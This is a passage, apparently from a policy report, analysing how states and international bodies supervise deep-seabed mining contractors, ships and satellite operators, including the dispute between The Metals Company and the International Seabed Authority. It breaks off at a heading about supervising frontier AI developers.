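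Defenders can reply that states combined the two tasks on purpose. If the minerals belong to mankind, some public body has to manage them and collect the payment. The royalties would go to states, not to the officials who grant contracts. The ISA's record also counts against the idea that the industry controls it. The Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) confirms that the ISA has not authorized any commercial mines in more than 30 years.

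The reply is fair so far, but the temptation will be greater once royalties begin and members depend on them. An inspectorate with its own budget and the power to publish its findings would reduce the problem without a new treaty. The draft rules contain parts of such a system, including a chief inspector and a compliance committee.

### A company that can sue its regulator

The ISA can question a seabed contractor even if the contractor's sponsoring state has stopped supervising it. Space law has no similar body, so if a national regulator stops supervising a satellite, no international agency has a contract to enforce. A satellite operator that wants to challenge its regulator normally has to do so in a national court.

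The contract also gives the company rights against the ISA. Either side can take the other to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, or send a purely contractual dispute to commercial arbitration. The Chamber may not replace the ISA's policy judgments with its own, but it can decide whether the ISA exceeded its powers or broke the contract. NORI and its Tongan counterpart used this right to bring a dispute in 2026. Companies that must spend heavily before earning anything have good reason to want this protection, and a regulator that may have to defend its decisions in court is less likely to treat them arbitrarily. The drawback is that disputes cause delay and burden the ISA, a small organization with little money for lawsuits.

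Having two supervisors can also make each less careful. Nauru's small office may rely on the ISA to notice a breach, while the ISA's part-time Commission sends its questions to the sponsor and waits for a reply. The ISA's contractual powers apply only to companies that want a contract, so they are weaker against a company that thinks it can get permission to mine elsewhere.

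## What happens when a company seeks a licence outside the treaty?

The Metals Company (TMC), a Canadian firm, owns two of the ISA's contractors, NORI and its Tongan counterpart, Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd (TOML). Its American subsidiary, TMC USA, has asked the United States, which never joined UNCLOS, for permission to mine. Much of the seabed that TMC USA wants is already under contract to NORI and TOML. If the US government agrees, TMC could mine the common heritage of mankind without the ISA's approval.

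TMC tried the ISA first.

### The two-year rule

The 1994 Implementation Agreement protects companies in case ISA members never agree on mining rules. A state whose company intends to apply for a mine can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses that deadline while an application is pending, it must "none the less consider and provisionally approve" the applicant's plan. It must judge the plan by UNCLOS, the Agreement and any rules it has adopted provisionally.

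Nauru made this request on NORI's behalf in June 2021, and the two years ended on 9 July 2023 with no rules adopted. By then governments disagreed about how the Council would have to handle an application. Read literally, the clause obliges the Council to approve any application it receives, but some governments argued that it cannot "consider" a plan without being free to reject it. The word "provisionally" also created a problem for the company, because lenders would want to know what would happen to the mine if the final rules were stricter.

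No mining followed, mainly because neither NORI nor anyone else applied, and the two-year rule helps only a company with a pending application. In 2023 the Council set a new target of 2025 and declared that commercial mining should not begin without rules. The declaration could not repeal the two-year rule, which still applies, but it suggested to NORI that governments would not welcome an application. TMC later announced that NORI would apply in June 2025, but the company changed course before then.

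### The American route

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that near the end of a Council meeting in Kingston in March 2025, delegates learned that TMC USA intended to apply under American law. That law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 (DSHMRA), lets NOAA license American citizens and companies to explore and mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. Congress passed it as a stopgap while the UNCLOS negotiations continued.

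Before issuing a licence, NOAA must find that the project is unlikely to do significant environmental harm or lead to armed conflict. The project also must not interfere unreasonably with other countries' freedoms on the high seas or conflict with a treaty in force for the United States. UNCLOS is not in force for the United States, so an ISA contract over the same area does not in itself prevent NOAA from issuing a licence. Congress expected to share some of the proceeds internationally and created a tax on nodules to fund this, but the tax lapsed in 1990, before anyone had mined.

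Several allies, including Britain, West Germany, France and Japan, passed similar laws in the early 1980s and agreed with the United States to avoid overlapping claims, so an American licence had some value abroad. All of those allies have since joined UNCLOS, which forbids its parties from recognizing rights to seabed minerals acquired outside Part XI.

Companies made little use of DSHMRA for decades. Lockheed Martin held two American exploration licences from the 1980s, yet it set up a British subsidiary, UK Seabed Resources, to obtain ISA contracts, presumably because it thought an American licence was too uncertain a basis for a mine.

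In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14285, which directed agencies to help companies mine the deep seabed, including in areas beyond national jurisdiction, as EJIL: Talk! recounts. The order also asked officials to study an international scheme for sharing the benefits, although UNCLOS already assigns that task to the ISA. TMC USA applied for a licence five days after the order was signed.

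American applicants used to obtain an exploration licence, survey the site, and then apply for a commercial recovery permit, which allows mining. In January 2026 NOAA issued a rule that lets a company apply for both at once, and TMC USA promptly filed a combined application. Combining them is reasonable when a company has already studied the site for more than a decade. It is harder to defend for a newcomer, because exploration is supposed to produce the evidence for deciding whether mining is acceptable. NOAA can still refuse a permit if the evidence is thin, but it would be reviewing a newcomer's proposed mine before the company had done much of the research.

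Other companies have applied too. Schuler (2026), in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, reports that NOAA found that an exploration application from Deep Sea Minerals Corp. was in "substantial compliance", an early stage of review. In August NOAA announced that it would study the environmental effects of exploration, according to Stevenson (2026), in *NOAA to study environmental effects of deep-sea mining*.

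TMC USA's application has gone furthest. NOAA certified the exploration part, its first certification under DSHMRA since President Trump returned to office. On 30 September two conservation groups sued, alleging that NOAA withheld material the public is legally entitled to see, including studies of the likely effects and evidence that the company qualifies for a licence. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' account. The claim concerns American procedure, not the status of the Area, so if the groups win, NOAA will most likely have to publish the documents and repeat the certification.

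TMC said on 9 November that it expected NOAA to decide on both the licence and the permit by mid-December. Its shares rose 13% that morning, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). NOAA does not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

### How much seabed is at stake?

TMC USA's requests are large even by the standards of ISA contracts.

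| Claim | Area (square kilometres) |
|---|---|
| NORI's ISA exploration contract | 74,830 |
| TOML's ISA exploration contract | About 74,700 |
| TMC USA's request to explore, April 2025 | 199,895 |
| TMC USA's request to mine, April 2025 | 25,160 |
| TMC USA's request to mine, January 2026 | About 65,000 |

The 2025 exploration request was about a third larger than the two ISA contracts combined. The latest mining request covers an area roughly the size of Latvia.

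Antsygina's *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted* describes the overlap with NORI's and TOML's areas as substantial. The overlap is also convenient for TMC, because an ISA contract keeps every other ISA contractor out of the area and an American licence keeps out other American companies. With both, TMC would have very few possible rivals for the same nodules. The contractor on the site is also TMC USA's own sister company. If TMC USA had asked for a site under contract to the German government's institute, Germany would have objected at once, and NOAA would have had to consider whether the mine interfered with another country's activities.

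### Does Part XI bind the United States?

The American argument begins with the rule that a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Before UNCLOS, the United States regarded seabed mining as one of the freedoms of the high seas, like fishing. President Reagan repeated that view in 1983 when explaining why his government would not sign. A state can also avoid being bound by a new customary rule if it objects persistently while the rule is forming, and DSHMRA is evidence of such an objection.

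DSHMRA also disclaims American sovereignty over the seabed and American ownership of it. On this view, a company that collects nodules owns the nodules but not the seabed, just as a trawler takes fish without claiming the sea. The United States makes the same distinction in space, where a 2015 law lets American companies own what they extract from the Moon or an asteroid.

Opponents reply that the common heritage principle has become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. They can cite a 1970 UN General Assembly declaration that the United States supported and no state opposed, UNCLOS's wide membership, and three decades in which nobody mined the Area commercially. American objections have also not been entirely consistent. The United States signed the 1994 Agreement, which met many of its complaints about Part XI, and was a provisional member of the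 ISA until 1998. Yuri Parkhomenko argues more broadly, in the International Progress Organization's *Maritime Order in the Global Era* (2026), that American mining in the Area undermines international law.

The ISA's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, said in March 2025 that any unilateral mining would violate international law. Her later note to the ISA Assembly, *Consideration of a request for an advisory opinion* (2026), is more cautious, acknowledging that no international tribunal has expressly declared the principle to be customary international law.

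The rule that no state may claim the Area as its territory is often conflated with the rule that nobody may mine there without an ISA contract. There is a strong case that the first is customary law, and the United States accepts it in its own statute. The second is much harder to derive from custom because it depends on an institution that UNCLOS created. Only a party to UNCLOS can sponsor a contractor, so the second rule would also exclude non-parties from a place that belongs to no state. A defender of the ISA can answer that the United States is free to join UNCLOS, and that American firms can use a subsidiary in another country, as Lockheed Martin did. This is a good practical answer, but it does not explain how the United States came to be bound by the second rule.

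The absence of mining since 1994 is weaker evidence of a customary rule against it than it seems. Restraint counts towards custom only when states hold back because they believe the law requires it, and for most of that period nobody had a profitable way to mine.

Mathlouthi's argument from customary pollution duties avoids this problem, because those duties would bind the United States whatever the status of Part XI. This is the easiest claim against the United States to defend, but a careful American permit could satisfy the duties and still bypass the ISA. DSHMRA already requires an environmental impact statement, so a dispute would probably be about how thorough NOAA's assessment was.

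### Three questions for NORI

The ISA has no power over NOAA, but it has contracts with NORI and TOML. In July 2025 its Council ordered an inquiry into contractors that might be breaking their obligations. It asked the Legal and Technical Commission to look especially at direct or indirect conduct that departed from the multilateral framework of UNCLOS.

In January 2026 the Secretary-General wrote to all the contractors. All of them, including NORI, replied that nothing had happened that might put them at risk of non-compliance. NORI added that the Secretary-General had no power to supervise contractors actively and that the Council's decision was unlawful. The Commission then chose NORI and TOML for further questions.

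A letter of 16 March put three to NORI, which the Seabed Disputes Chamber's order reproduces (ITLOS).

1. Had NORI done or planned anything, directly or indirectly, that might help someone appropriate part of the Area or its resources outside UNCLOS?
2. Had it done or planned anything inconsistent with its exclusive rights in its contract area?
3. Had it shared exploration data, or did it plan to, with anyone outside the framework of its contract?

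Instead of answering, NORI asked what procedure the Commission was following, which legal rules the questions were based on and what evidence had prompted them. The Commission's chair replied in May that the members were not in session and she could not speak for them. The deadline for answers remained 31 May. On 5 June NORI sued the ISA, and TOML brought a parallel case.

The ISA had reason to call its questions straightforward, since NORI must have known whether it had given its data to a sister company. But a truthful answer might lose NORI the contract, so it also had good reason to ask what would count as a breach. The ISA offered to extend the deadline to 5 July and to hold consultations, but only after NORI had gone to court.

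NORI's request for protection put its own contract extension at risk. On 29 June the Chamber's president called on both sides to do nothing that might interfere with a future order. The ISA interpreted this broadly and suspended work on the inquiry and on NORI's application to extend its contract, which was due to expire on 22 July. NORI then had to press for work on the extension to resume, and on 7 July the Commission decided to go ahead with it.

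### What the Chamber ordered

The Chamber ruled unanimously on 18 July 2026. Its orders are provisional measures, which protect the parties' rights until the court decides the case.

| Request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| NORI: suspend the inquiry | Not granted |
| NORI: block any findings or reports from the inquiry until final judgment | Not granted |
| NORI: keep the inquiry from harming its application for an extension | No specific ban; the ISA must follow fair procedure in both matters |
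| NORI: forbid the ISA to aggravate the dispute | Granted, but binding on both sides |
| ISA: reject all of NORI's requests | Not granted |
| ISA: make the contractors pay its costs | Not granted; each side pays its own |

The most practical part of the order requires the ISA to explain its procedure and its questions, so that NORI can "respond meaningfully" within a reasonable time. The Chamber also recorded the ISA's promise to keep the inquiry and the extension separate. TOML obtained much the same order (ITLOS), without the part about an extension.

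The ISA has since stated that its inquiry "remains in effect" and will continue with due regard to the law (International Seabed Authority). NORI therefore gained an explanation and some time, but it will still have to answer the inquiry.

### Why judges can review the procedure but not the decision

The ISA argued that the Chamber lacked jurisdiction because Article 189 of UNCLOS bars it from reviewing how the ISA uses its discretionary powers. The ISA's lawyers said that deciding whether to question a contractor is discretionary by nature, and that the treaty's drafters did not want judges to micromanage an investigation.

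NORI accepted that the ISA could choose whether to ask questions, but argued that it had to be fair. The Chamber agreed for the time being, holding that observing due process is "extraneous to the exercise by the Authority of its discretionary powers". It relied heavily on the ISA's own documents. In March 2026 the Council had told the Commission to ensure "due process, transparency and fairness at every stage" of this inquiry.

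Suppose the Commission concludes that NORI has helped its American sister company and recommends termination, and the Council agrees. The Chamber could not replace termination with a warning just because it thought termination too harsh, but it could intervene if the ISA had never shown NORI the evidence or had given it only two days to reply.

The distinction will be harder to apply in less extreme cases. An investigator has to decide how much evidence to disclose and when, and those decisions involve both fairness and judgment. If the Chamber examined each of them closely, it would be supervising the inquiry after all. It avoided that here by leaving the ISA to work out what to disclose.

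The Chamber reasoned that it had to act early because a lost opportunity to be heard is hard to restore, and money is a poor substitute. That reasoning is sound, but it gives a contractor under investigation an incentive to sue as soon as it receives a first letter. Louisa Casson of Greenpeace called the litigation a "distraction tactic". Antsygina thinks this is only partly right, since the companies won a unanimous ruling that protects every contractor, but agrees that the case takes up the ISA's time and supports TMC's claim that it is being treated unfairly.

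The finding on Article 189 is provisional. The Chamber decided only that it appeared to have jurisdiction, and it could decide otherwise when it hears the full case.

### Two contracts, two expiry dates

Soon after the order, the Council extended NORI's contract for five years, to 21 July 2031. A refusal would have been hard to justify, because the inquiry had produced no finding against the company and the ISA had just promised in court to keep the inquiry and the extension separate. The extension does not protect NORI from later sanctions.

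TOML's contract expires on 11 January 2027, and the Council does not plan to meet again until March. NORI and the ISA disagreed about what happens in such a gap during the NORI case. NORI pointed to a paragraph in the ISA's procedures under which a contract continues until the Council can meet and decide on the application. The ISA warned that NORI's contract would expire on 22 July unless the Commission considered the extension in time. The Commission did so, and nobody had to settle the disagreement. TOML may raise it again, perhaps after NOAA has decided whether to let TOML's sister company mine.

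### Can the ISA treat sister companies as one?

NORI, TOML and TMC USA have the same owner but are legally separate companies. The principle of separate legal personality is usually traced to the English case *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), and every major legal system has a version of it. A company is not normally responsible for what its parent does, and even less so for what a sister company does if it holds no shares in it. NORI can therefore say that it has never applied to NOAA for anything.

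The contract does not clearly close this gap. Its duty to obey the applicable law covers the contractor's employees, subcontractors, agents and others working for it, but only in operations under the contract. TMC USA does not work for NORI and would mine under an American permit.

A court could get around this problem by disregarding the legal separation between the companies. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice accepted that courts may look behind a company's separate personality to prevent misuse, including the evasion of legal obligations. Antsygina reports that Judge Kittichaisaree, in a declaration attached to the July orders, similarly wrote that the Chamber could decide at the merits stage whether the applicants' conduct amounts to "an evasion of treaty obligations". But courts use this power sparingly, and TMC could answer that companies everywhere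 set up separate subsidiaries for separate countries, and that it announced its American plans openly.

Another possibility is to borrow from European competition law, which treats a parent and its subsidiaries as a single undertaking if the parent controls how they behave in the market. A contributor to EJIL: Talk! has connected this "economic unity" theory with the ISA's discretion to refuse extensions. It fits TMC's structure well, since one parent owns all three companies outright. But the theory was developed for competition law, and neither UNCLOS nor the exploration contract includes it. The ISA's members could add it to the mining rules, where they are already negotiating a test of effective control, but applying it for the first time to contracts signed in 2011 and 2012 would be risky.

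The ISA's best approach is probably to examine NORI's own conduct, which was the purpose of the March questions. NORI is already party to an arrangement that anticipates mining outside the ISA, because its agreement with Nauru provides for payments if another TMC subsidiary mines under an American permit. NORI also did the work, under its ISA contract, that produced most of what TMC knows about the best part of the site. TMC USA's first request to mine covered the same block where NORI had tested a nodule collector in 2022.

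Neither fact proves a breach. A promise to compensate Nauru involves no mining, and companies routinely share data with their parent companies. The Chamber remarked in its July order that a contractor has no title to the Area's resources, and that its authority to explore is inseparable from the UNCLOS system (ITLOS). Based on that remark, a court might decide that NORI cannot use knowledge it gained under that authority to help someone else mine without such authority. But the court would still have to find a specific obligation that NORI had broken.

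Even a clear finding against NORI would leave the ISA with a difficult choice. If it terminates the contracts, it loses its only direct leverage over the TMC group. It could offer the site to another contractor, but few companies would want an area where an American permit holder may already be working. If it leaves the contracts in place, TMC keeps an exclusive claim under each system and can use whichever turns out better. TMC fought to keep NORI's contract, which suggests it still sees some value in the ISA route, perhaps as insurance against a future American president with different views.

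### What can the members do?

The ISA cannot give orders to the United States, so it has to work through its members. Under Article 137 of UNCLOS, those members may not recognize rights to minerals taken from the Area without following Part XI. This could cause TMC real difficulty, because it depends on businesses in UNCLOS member countries. Allseas, the contractor whose ship lifted the nodules in the 2022 trial, has its head office in Switzerland and large operations in the Netherlands. A Japanese smelter has processed a trial batch, and TMC itself is incorporated in Canada.

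How much the treaty requires of each government is unsettled. In a legal opinion for Greenpeace, Nollkaemper (2026) examined what Articles 137 and 139 require of the Netherlands and, more tentatively, how Dutch law might enforce those duties. A government could refuse to treat an American permit as a valid title to the nodules. It is harder to say whether it must also stop a local company from carrying or smelting them. If each government decides this alone, TMC can move the work to whichever country interprets its duties most narrowly.

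Carvalho proposed in June 2026 that the Assembly ask the Seabed Disputes Chamber for guidance on whether the ban on appropriating the Area is customary law and what members' duties of non-recognition involve. At the July session members unanimously reaffirmed that only the ISA may regulate mining in the Area, but they could not agree to send the questions. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reports that consensus was "distant", with objections to both the substance and the procedure. Instead, the Assembly asked Malta to oversee a compilation of members' views.

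Members' hesitation to seek an opinion is understandable. A finding that the principle is not customary law would considerably strengthen the American position, while the opposite finding might require members to turn away metal that their industries want, or to confront an ally and major trading partner over it. But without an opinion, governments will have to decide what non-recognition means when the first cargo arrives, after a company and its investors have already committed themselves.

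The value of a permit from outside UNCLOS depends on which state issues it. A small non-party could pass a law like DSHMRA, but its permit would be worth little if buyers and banks elsewhere doubted the title to the metal. An American permit gives a company access to a large domestic market and to courts that will protect its ownership there. The United States does not yet have a commercial plant for processing nodules, so for the first few years TMC may still need a smelter in an UNCLOS member state, which has promised not to recognize the company's right to the nodules. This gives UNCLOS members some influence over the project, but they will lose most of it if TMC or a competitor builds a plant in the United States.

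## Do companies choose the states that supervise them least?

A ship has the nationality of the state that registers it, and its owner can usually choose that state. This state, called the flag state, must supervise the ship wherever it sails. Many countries register foreign-owned ships, and critics call these registries flags of convenience. American owners began using Panama's registry in the 1920s, partly so that passenger ships could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Since then, lower taxes and cheaper crews have mattered more.

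The world fleet could carry 2.5 billion tons at the start of 2026, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) by UNCTAD, the UN trade body. Liberia's register held 18% of that capacity, Panama's 14% and the Marshall Islands' 13%. Greek companies own more capacity than those of any other country, but only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, compared with about 5,400 for Liberia, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*. Companies based in Virginia operate the registries of Liberia and the Marshall Islands.

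### The genuine link

Article 91 of UNCLOS appears to limit the owner's choice. Each state may decide which ships to register, but "there must exist a genuine link" between the state and the ship. The treaty does not define the link.

In 1997 Guinea seized the tanker Saiga, which sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa and flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Its owner was Cypriot, its managers were Scottish, its charterer was Swiss and its crew were Ukrainian. Guinea argued that Saint Vincent had no genuine link to the ship because it had no power over the owner or operator, and that other states could therefore ignore the ship's nationality.

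ITLOS rejected this argument in *M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2)* (1999), relying largely on the drafting history. In 1956 the International Law Commission had proposed making the link a condition for other states to recognize a ship's nationality. Governments left that condition out of a 1958 convention on the high seas, and UNCLOS left it out too. ITLOS concluded that the link is meant to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, and that other states cannot use it to challenge a registration.

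Article 94 requires a flag state to effectively control its ships in administrative, technical and social matters, including seaworthiness and working conditions. If another state has clear grounds to think the flag state is failing to do this, it can report the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate. ITLOS found nothing in the article that would let the other state refuse to recognize the ship's right to fly the flag.

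The ruling makes practical sense, because if Guinea had won, any coastal state could have decided for itself that much of the world's merchant fleet had no valid nationality. But it leaves complaints about poor supervision to the government accused of it. In *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping*, ITLOS president Heidar (2026) stresses that the Tribunal has not yet had to decide what follows when a flag state is unwilling or unable to control a ship.

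### Inspection in port

Port states have probably done more than the genuine link requirement to curb weak supervision by flag states. On the high seas, a ship is almost entirely under its flag state's jurisdiction, but a port is part of another state's territory. Freedom of navigation does not apply there, and Heidar notes that it does not even include a right to leave port. A cargo ship earns money by loading and unloading, so its owner cannot keep it out of ports for long.

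Twenty-six European countries and Canada coordinate their inspections of foreign ships under an agreement called the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, or Paris MoU. Inspectors check things like fire doors, lifeboats and crew contracts, and can detain a ship until its owner repairs serious faults. Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026) reports 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found faults in 9,879 of them, detained the ship in 688 (4.18%) and banned 19 ships from the region's ports. The detention rate has risen for two years and is well above its pre-pandemic level.

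Most of the standards come from conventions of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. Port states apply the main conventions even to ships whose flag state has not joined them, so an owner gains little by choosing such a flag.

The Paris MoU also publishes white, grey and black lists of flags, based on three years of inspections. The lists use a detention rate of 7% as their reference point and allow a margin for chance. Liberian ships had 6,319 inspections in 2023–2025. For that many inspections, the threshold was 476 detentions for the black list and 408 for the white list, and Liberian ships had 276. A flag's place on the white list is worth money because it is one of the conditions for treating a ship as low-risk. Low-risk ships can go two years or more between routine inspections, while high-risk ships face one about every six months.

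### Ships that stay away from the inspectors

This system works poorly for the shadow fleet, the mostly old tankers that carry oil from countries such as Russia and Iran despite sanctions. Many pass European coasts without stopping at a European port.

Governments have therefore put pressure on the registries. Panama removed hundreds of sanctioned ships, according to RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*, but the use of false flags then rose sharply. A ship with a false flag has forged papers or a registration from a fake registry, and the country whose flag it flies may not know about it. In November 2026 an IMO database listed 587 such ships (Ship & Bunker, *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries*, 2026), or about one in every 200 ships worldwide. The same month, the United States sanctioned a network accused of running fraudulent registries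 for Iran's shadow fleet (Schuler, *U.S. Targets Fraudulent Ship Registries Used by Iran’s Shadow Fleet*, 2026).

A falsely flagged ship is legally stateless, which makes it easier for other countries to justify boarding it. European authorities detained about 13 tankers in the first half of 2026. As a result, the number of falsely flagged ships in the fleet that carries Russian oil fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 by the end of June, according to a count by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air reported in The Maritime Executive's *CREA*. But the Centre also counted 107 vessels that joined Russia's own registry between January 2025 and June 2026, 93 of which were already under sanctions. By December, Russia was speeding up registration to shield more ships, according to The Maritime Executive's *Russia Expedites Vessel Registrations as EU Cracks Down on Shadow Fleet*.

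These owners choose a flag for the protection it gives them. When a registry becomes stricter, they move to a weaker one, then to a forged one, and finally to a state that wants the oil trade to continue.

### Claims to orbits

Satellite operators need radio frequencies, and those that use geostationary orbit also need a position there. A government must claim these on their behalf by filing with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that generally gives priority to whoever files first. Filing is cheap compared with building a satellite, so a country can reserve frequencies and positions for satellites that may never be built.

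Around 1990, Tonga claimed 16 geostationary positions over the Pacific, although it had no satellites. A private company called Tongasat planned to rent the positions to foreign operators. INTELSAT protested, and Tonga settled for six. There is little sign that Tonga's customers came for light supervision, since it was offering a scarce location between Asia and America. The ITU later began asking for evidence that a planned satellite was real, such as the name of its manufacturer.

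In 2021 Rwanda filed for a far larger number, 327,320 satellites (Space in Africa, *Rwanda has submitted ITU filing for 27 orbital shells of 327,320 satellites*, 2021). That is about 13 times the number of payloads that all countries had launched by the end of 2025. Rwanda was working with E-Space, a company led by satellite entrepreneur Greg Wyler. Joseph Abakunda of the Rwanda Space Agency told Space Intel Report that the filing showed that Rwanda's regulation was "competitive on the global scale". The agency contrasted the filing with SpaceX's failure to get full American approval for nearly 30,000 satellites.

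The comparison is misleading, although it sounds like a government advertising itself as the easier regulator. An ITU filing does not authorize anyone to launch, and the United States had made its own filings for SpaceX's satellites in 2019. Rwanda has also said that it wants strict safety rules and debris removal, according to *Rwanda still wants 300,000+ satellites* (Forrester, 2022).

The ITU now limits such claims with deadlines. An operator has seven years to start using its frequencies and two more to launch 10% of the constellation, or the ITU scales the claim down. Keeping the full claim in Rwanda's filing would require launching about 33,000 satellites by 2030.

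There is little evidence that operators choose a licensing state for its light rules or cheap insurance. The United States has no general insurance requirement in orbit and is home to most new satellites, but American companies have their investors, engineers and customers there anyway. When the FCC refused Swarm a licence, the company launched without one rather than seek a more lenient licence elsewhere. Britain's cap on the indemnity that operators owe the government is better evidence that states compete for operators, since Parliament was responding to an industry that found the old terms too hard, though capping liability is not the same as weakening safety rules.

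### Who controls a seabed contractor?

Like NORI and TOML, which the Canadian company TMC owns, other sponsored contractors also depend on foreign companies. Kiribati's contractor, Marawa, belongs to the government but relied on TMC for its exploration work until 2025. *Deep Trouble*, an older report on the industry, also describes the Cook Islands contractor's links with the Belgian dredging group DEME.

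Under UNCLOS, a contractor needs a second sponsor if another state party or its nationals have "effective control" of it. The *Briefing paper on Effective Control* (2024) from the International Seabed Authority (ISA) acknowledges that no ISA rule clearly defines the term and describes two approaches. Under the first, control lies with the state that has legal power to regulate the company, mainly the state where it is incorporated. Under the second, control depends on who owns and manages the company. In practice, the ISA has accepted registration in the sponsoring state as enough, according to *Effective control and state sponsorship in deep seabed mining* (2024).

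The choice would make a large difference to NORI.

| | Regulatory control | Economic control |
|---|---|---|
| Who must sponsor NORI | Nauru | Nauru and probably Canada |
| Whether NORI qualifies for a reserved area | Yes | Probably not |
| Whom victims can claim from if the sponsors' carelessness caused damage | Nauru | Nauru or Canada, for the full amount |
| Main weakness | A subsidiary with few local ties can qualify | Owners can be hard to trace and can change |

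The rules on reserved areas are the most serious issue for TMC. UNCLOS opens these areas to companies that a developing state sponsors and that are "effectively controlled by it or by other developing State" (quoted in International Seabed Authority, *Effective Control*, 2025). If ownership determines effective control, NORI and TOML should probably not have received their areas. Securing the second sponsor could also be a serious obstacle, because Canada has supported a moratorium on seabed mining since 2023 and might refuse to sponsor anyone.

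The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition (2023) argues that effective control must mean more than incorporation, because UNCLOS requires two sponsors when a company has the nationality of one state and is under the effective control of another. This argument is strong, since the two-sponsor rule would almost never apply if incorporation settled both nationality and control.

Supporters of the regulatory approach can answer that a sponsor's main task is to enforce rules, and that Nauru has legal power over a Nauruan company whoever owns its shares. Shareholdings can also change daily on a stock exchange. TMC has large investors in several countries, and the ISA would have to decide how far up the chain of owners to look.

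Both sides cite other fields of law. According to a presentation by the International Seabed Authority (2023), its Secretariat and a separate paper both considered the law on ships and aircraft but drew different lessons from it. The separate paper found that this law supported a test of economic control, and it warned that companies would shop for a sponsor if each state could define control for itself. Aviation fits that view quite well, because many agreements on air routes let a country turn away a foreign airline unless nationals of the airline's home state own most of it and control it. The Saiga ruling supports the other side, because it concerns what the flag state does after registration, not the owner's nationality.

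The economic control test would also leave a gap, because the second sponsor has to be a party to UNCLOS and the United States is not one. A British contractor with a Canadian parent would need sponsorship from both Britain and Canada, but one with an American parent would still need only Britain's.

A strict ownership test could also shut out poor countries. In a 2010 proposal circulated by the International Seabed Authority, Nauru argued that states like it lacked the money and technology to mine and had to work with private companies, much as other developing countries rely on foreign investment. A strict test might leave the reserved areas mainly to richer developing states such as China and Singapore. A more moderate test could let Nauru keep a foreign partner but require Nauru to hold real decision-making power, such as the power to choose managers and stop work. The parent company's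 home state could then act as a second sponsor in areas that the treaty doesn't reserve for developing countries.

### Is there a race to the bottom?

The usual theory is that companies move to the states with the weakest rules, and other states then weaken their own rules to keep business. If that were true of shipping today, the most popular flags should have the worst ships. Ship detentions under the Paris MoU are a reasonable test of this prediction.

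| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% |
| United Kingdom | 696 | 19 | 2.7% |
| Greece | 544 | 15 | 2.8% |
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23% |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 29% |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 32% |

Malta and the Marshall Islands, whose registers are open to foreign owners, do about as well as Greece and Britain. Panama does noticeably worse but is still on the white list. The three worst flags accounted for about 1% of inspections and 8% of detentions. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports similar results from the shipowners' own association, which found at most one potential weakness across 19 criteria at each of the five largest open registers.

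The detention figures cover only ships that call at European ports, and owners may send their better ships there. The figures also don't measure taxes or wages, where competition between flags may well have lowered what states require. But on safety, most owners seem to want a flag that gets their ships through port quickly, while a small group looks for a state that won't scrutinize them. Lloyd's List reports that Panama's fleet shrank by 1.9% as it removed shadow fleet ships and set age limits. The fleets of Liberia and Malta grew over a similar period, although both have better detention records than Panama.

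Seabed companies' motives are harder to separate. NORI needed a developing state as its sponsor to get a reserved area, which earlier exploration had already shown to be valuable, so its choice of Nauru doesn't prove that it wanted weak supervision. Nauru and Tonga had no seabed mining statutes when their contractors applied in 2008, which may have attracted the companies but also left them no statutes to compare. Other private contractors went to Britain, Belgium and Singapore, which have far more capacity to supervise them. TMC seems to have applied later to the United States for speed and a large market, though this route would also avoid the ISA's review.

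There is better evidence that a sponsor can weaken its supervision after a company arrives, as Nauru did in its 2025 agreement with NORI. A small state with one valuable contractor has little bargaining power, even if the company first came for the reserved area. The Seabed Disputes Chamber's warning about sponsoring states of convenience is therefore still relevant, although lax supervision is not the only reason companies choose a sponsor.

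### Do satellites and mines have a port?

Port inspection works because ships repeatedly need to enter ports that other states control. States have two similar opportunities to supervise satellite operators. Each satellite passes once through a launch site, where officials could check its licence and disposal plan. After launch, the operator still needs customers, ground stations and permission to use radio frequencies in the countries it serves.

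Governments can attach conditions to that permission. The FCC already does so with its five-year disposal limit, and the EU Space Act would do it more broadly. Viasat's *Market Access for Satellite Services in the New Space Age* (2026) urges countries to review the effects of a large constellation before letting it sell services, even if they have usually accepted foreign licences without much scrutiny. Viasat competes with those constellations, so it would benefit from extra hurdles for them. Still, such conditions apply to an operator whichever state it has chosen. They are least effective for satellites with no foreign customers, such as many military ones, and in small countries that want the internet service too much to refuse it.

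A mining company has to bring its nodules ashore and sell them to a smelter. A port state could demand proof of an ISA contract before letting the cargo in, much as ports apply the main shipping conventions to ships from countries that have not joined them. UNCLOS members have not agreed on whether their duty not to recognize claims made outside the convention requires them to demand this proof. Mining companies could also avoid this check more easily than container ships can avoid port inspection. A container ship calls at ports in many countries, while a mine might need only one port and one smelter, so a single country willing to accept the nodules could be enough.

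Landing controls could keep out metal mined without a contract, but they would reveal little about how a licensed company had mined its metal. An inspector at the dock can see a ship's broken fire door but cannot judge the sediment plume that mining caused by examining a cargo of nodules.

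## What would authorization and supervision of frontier AI developers look like?

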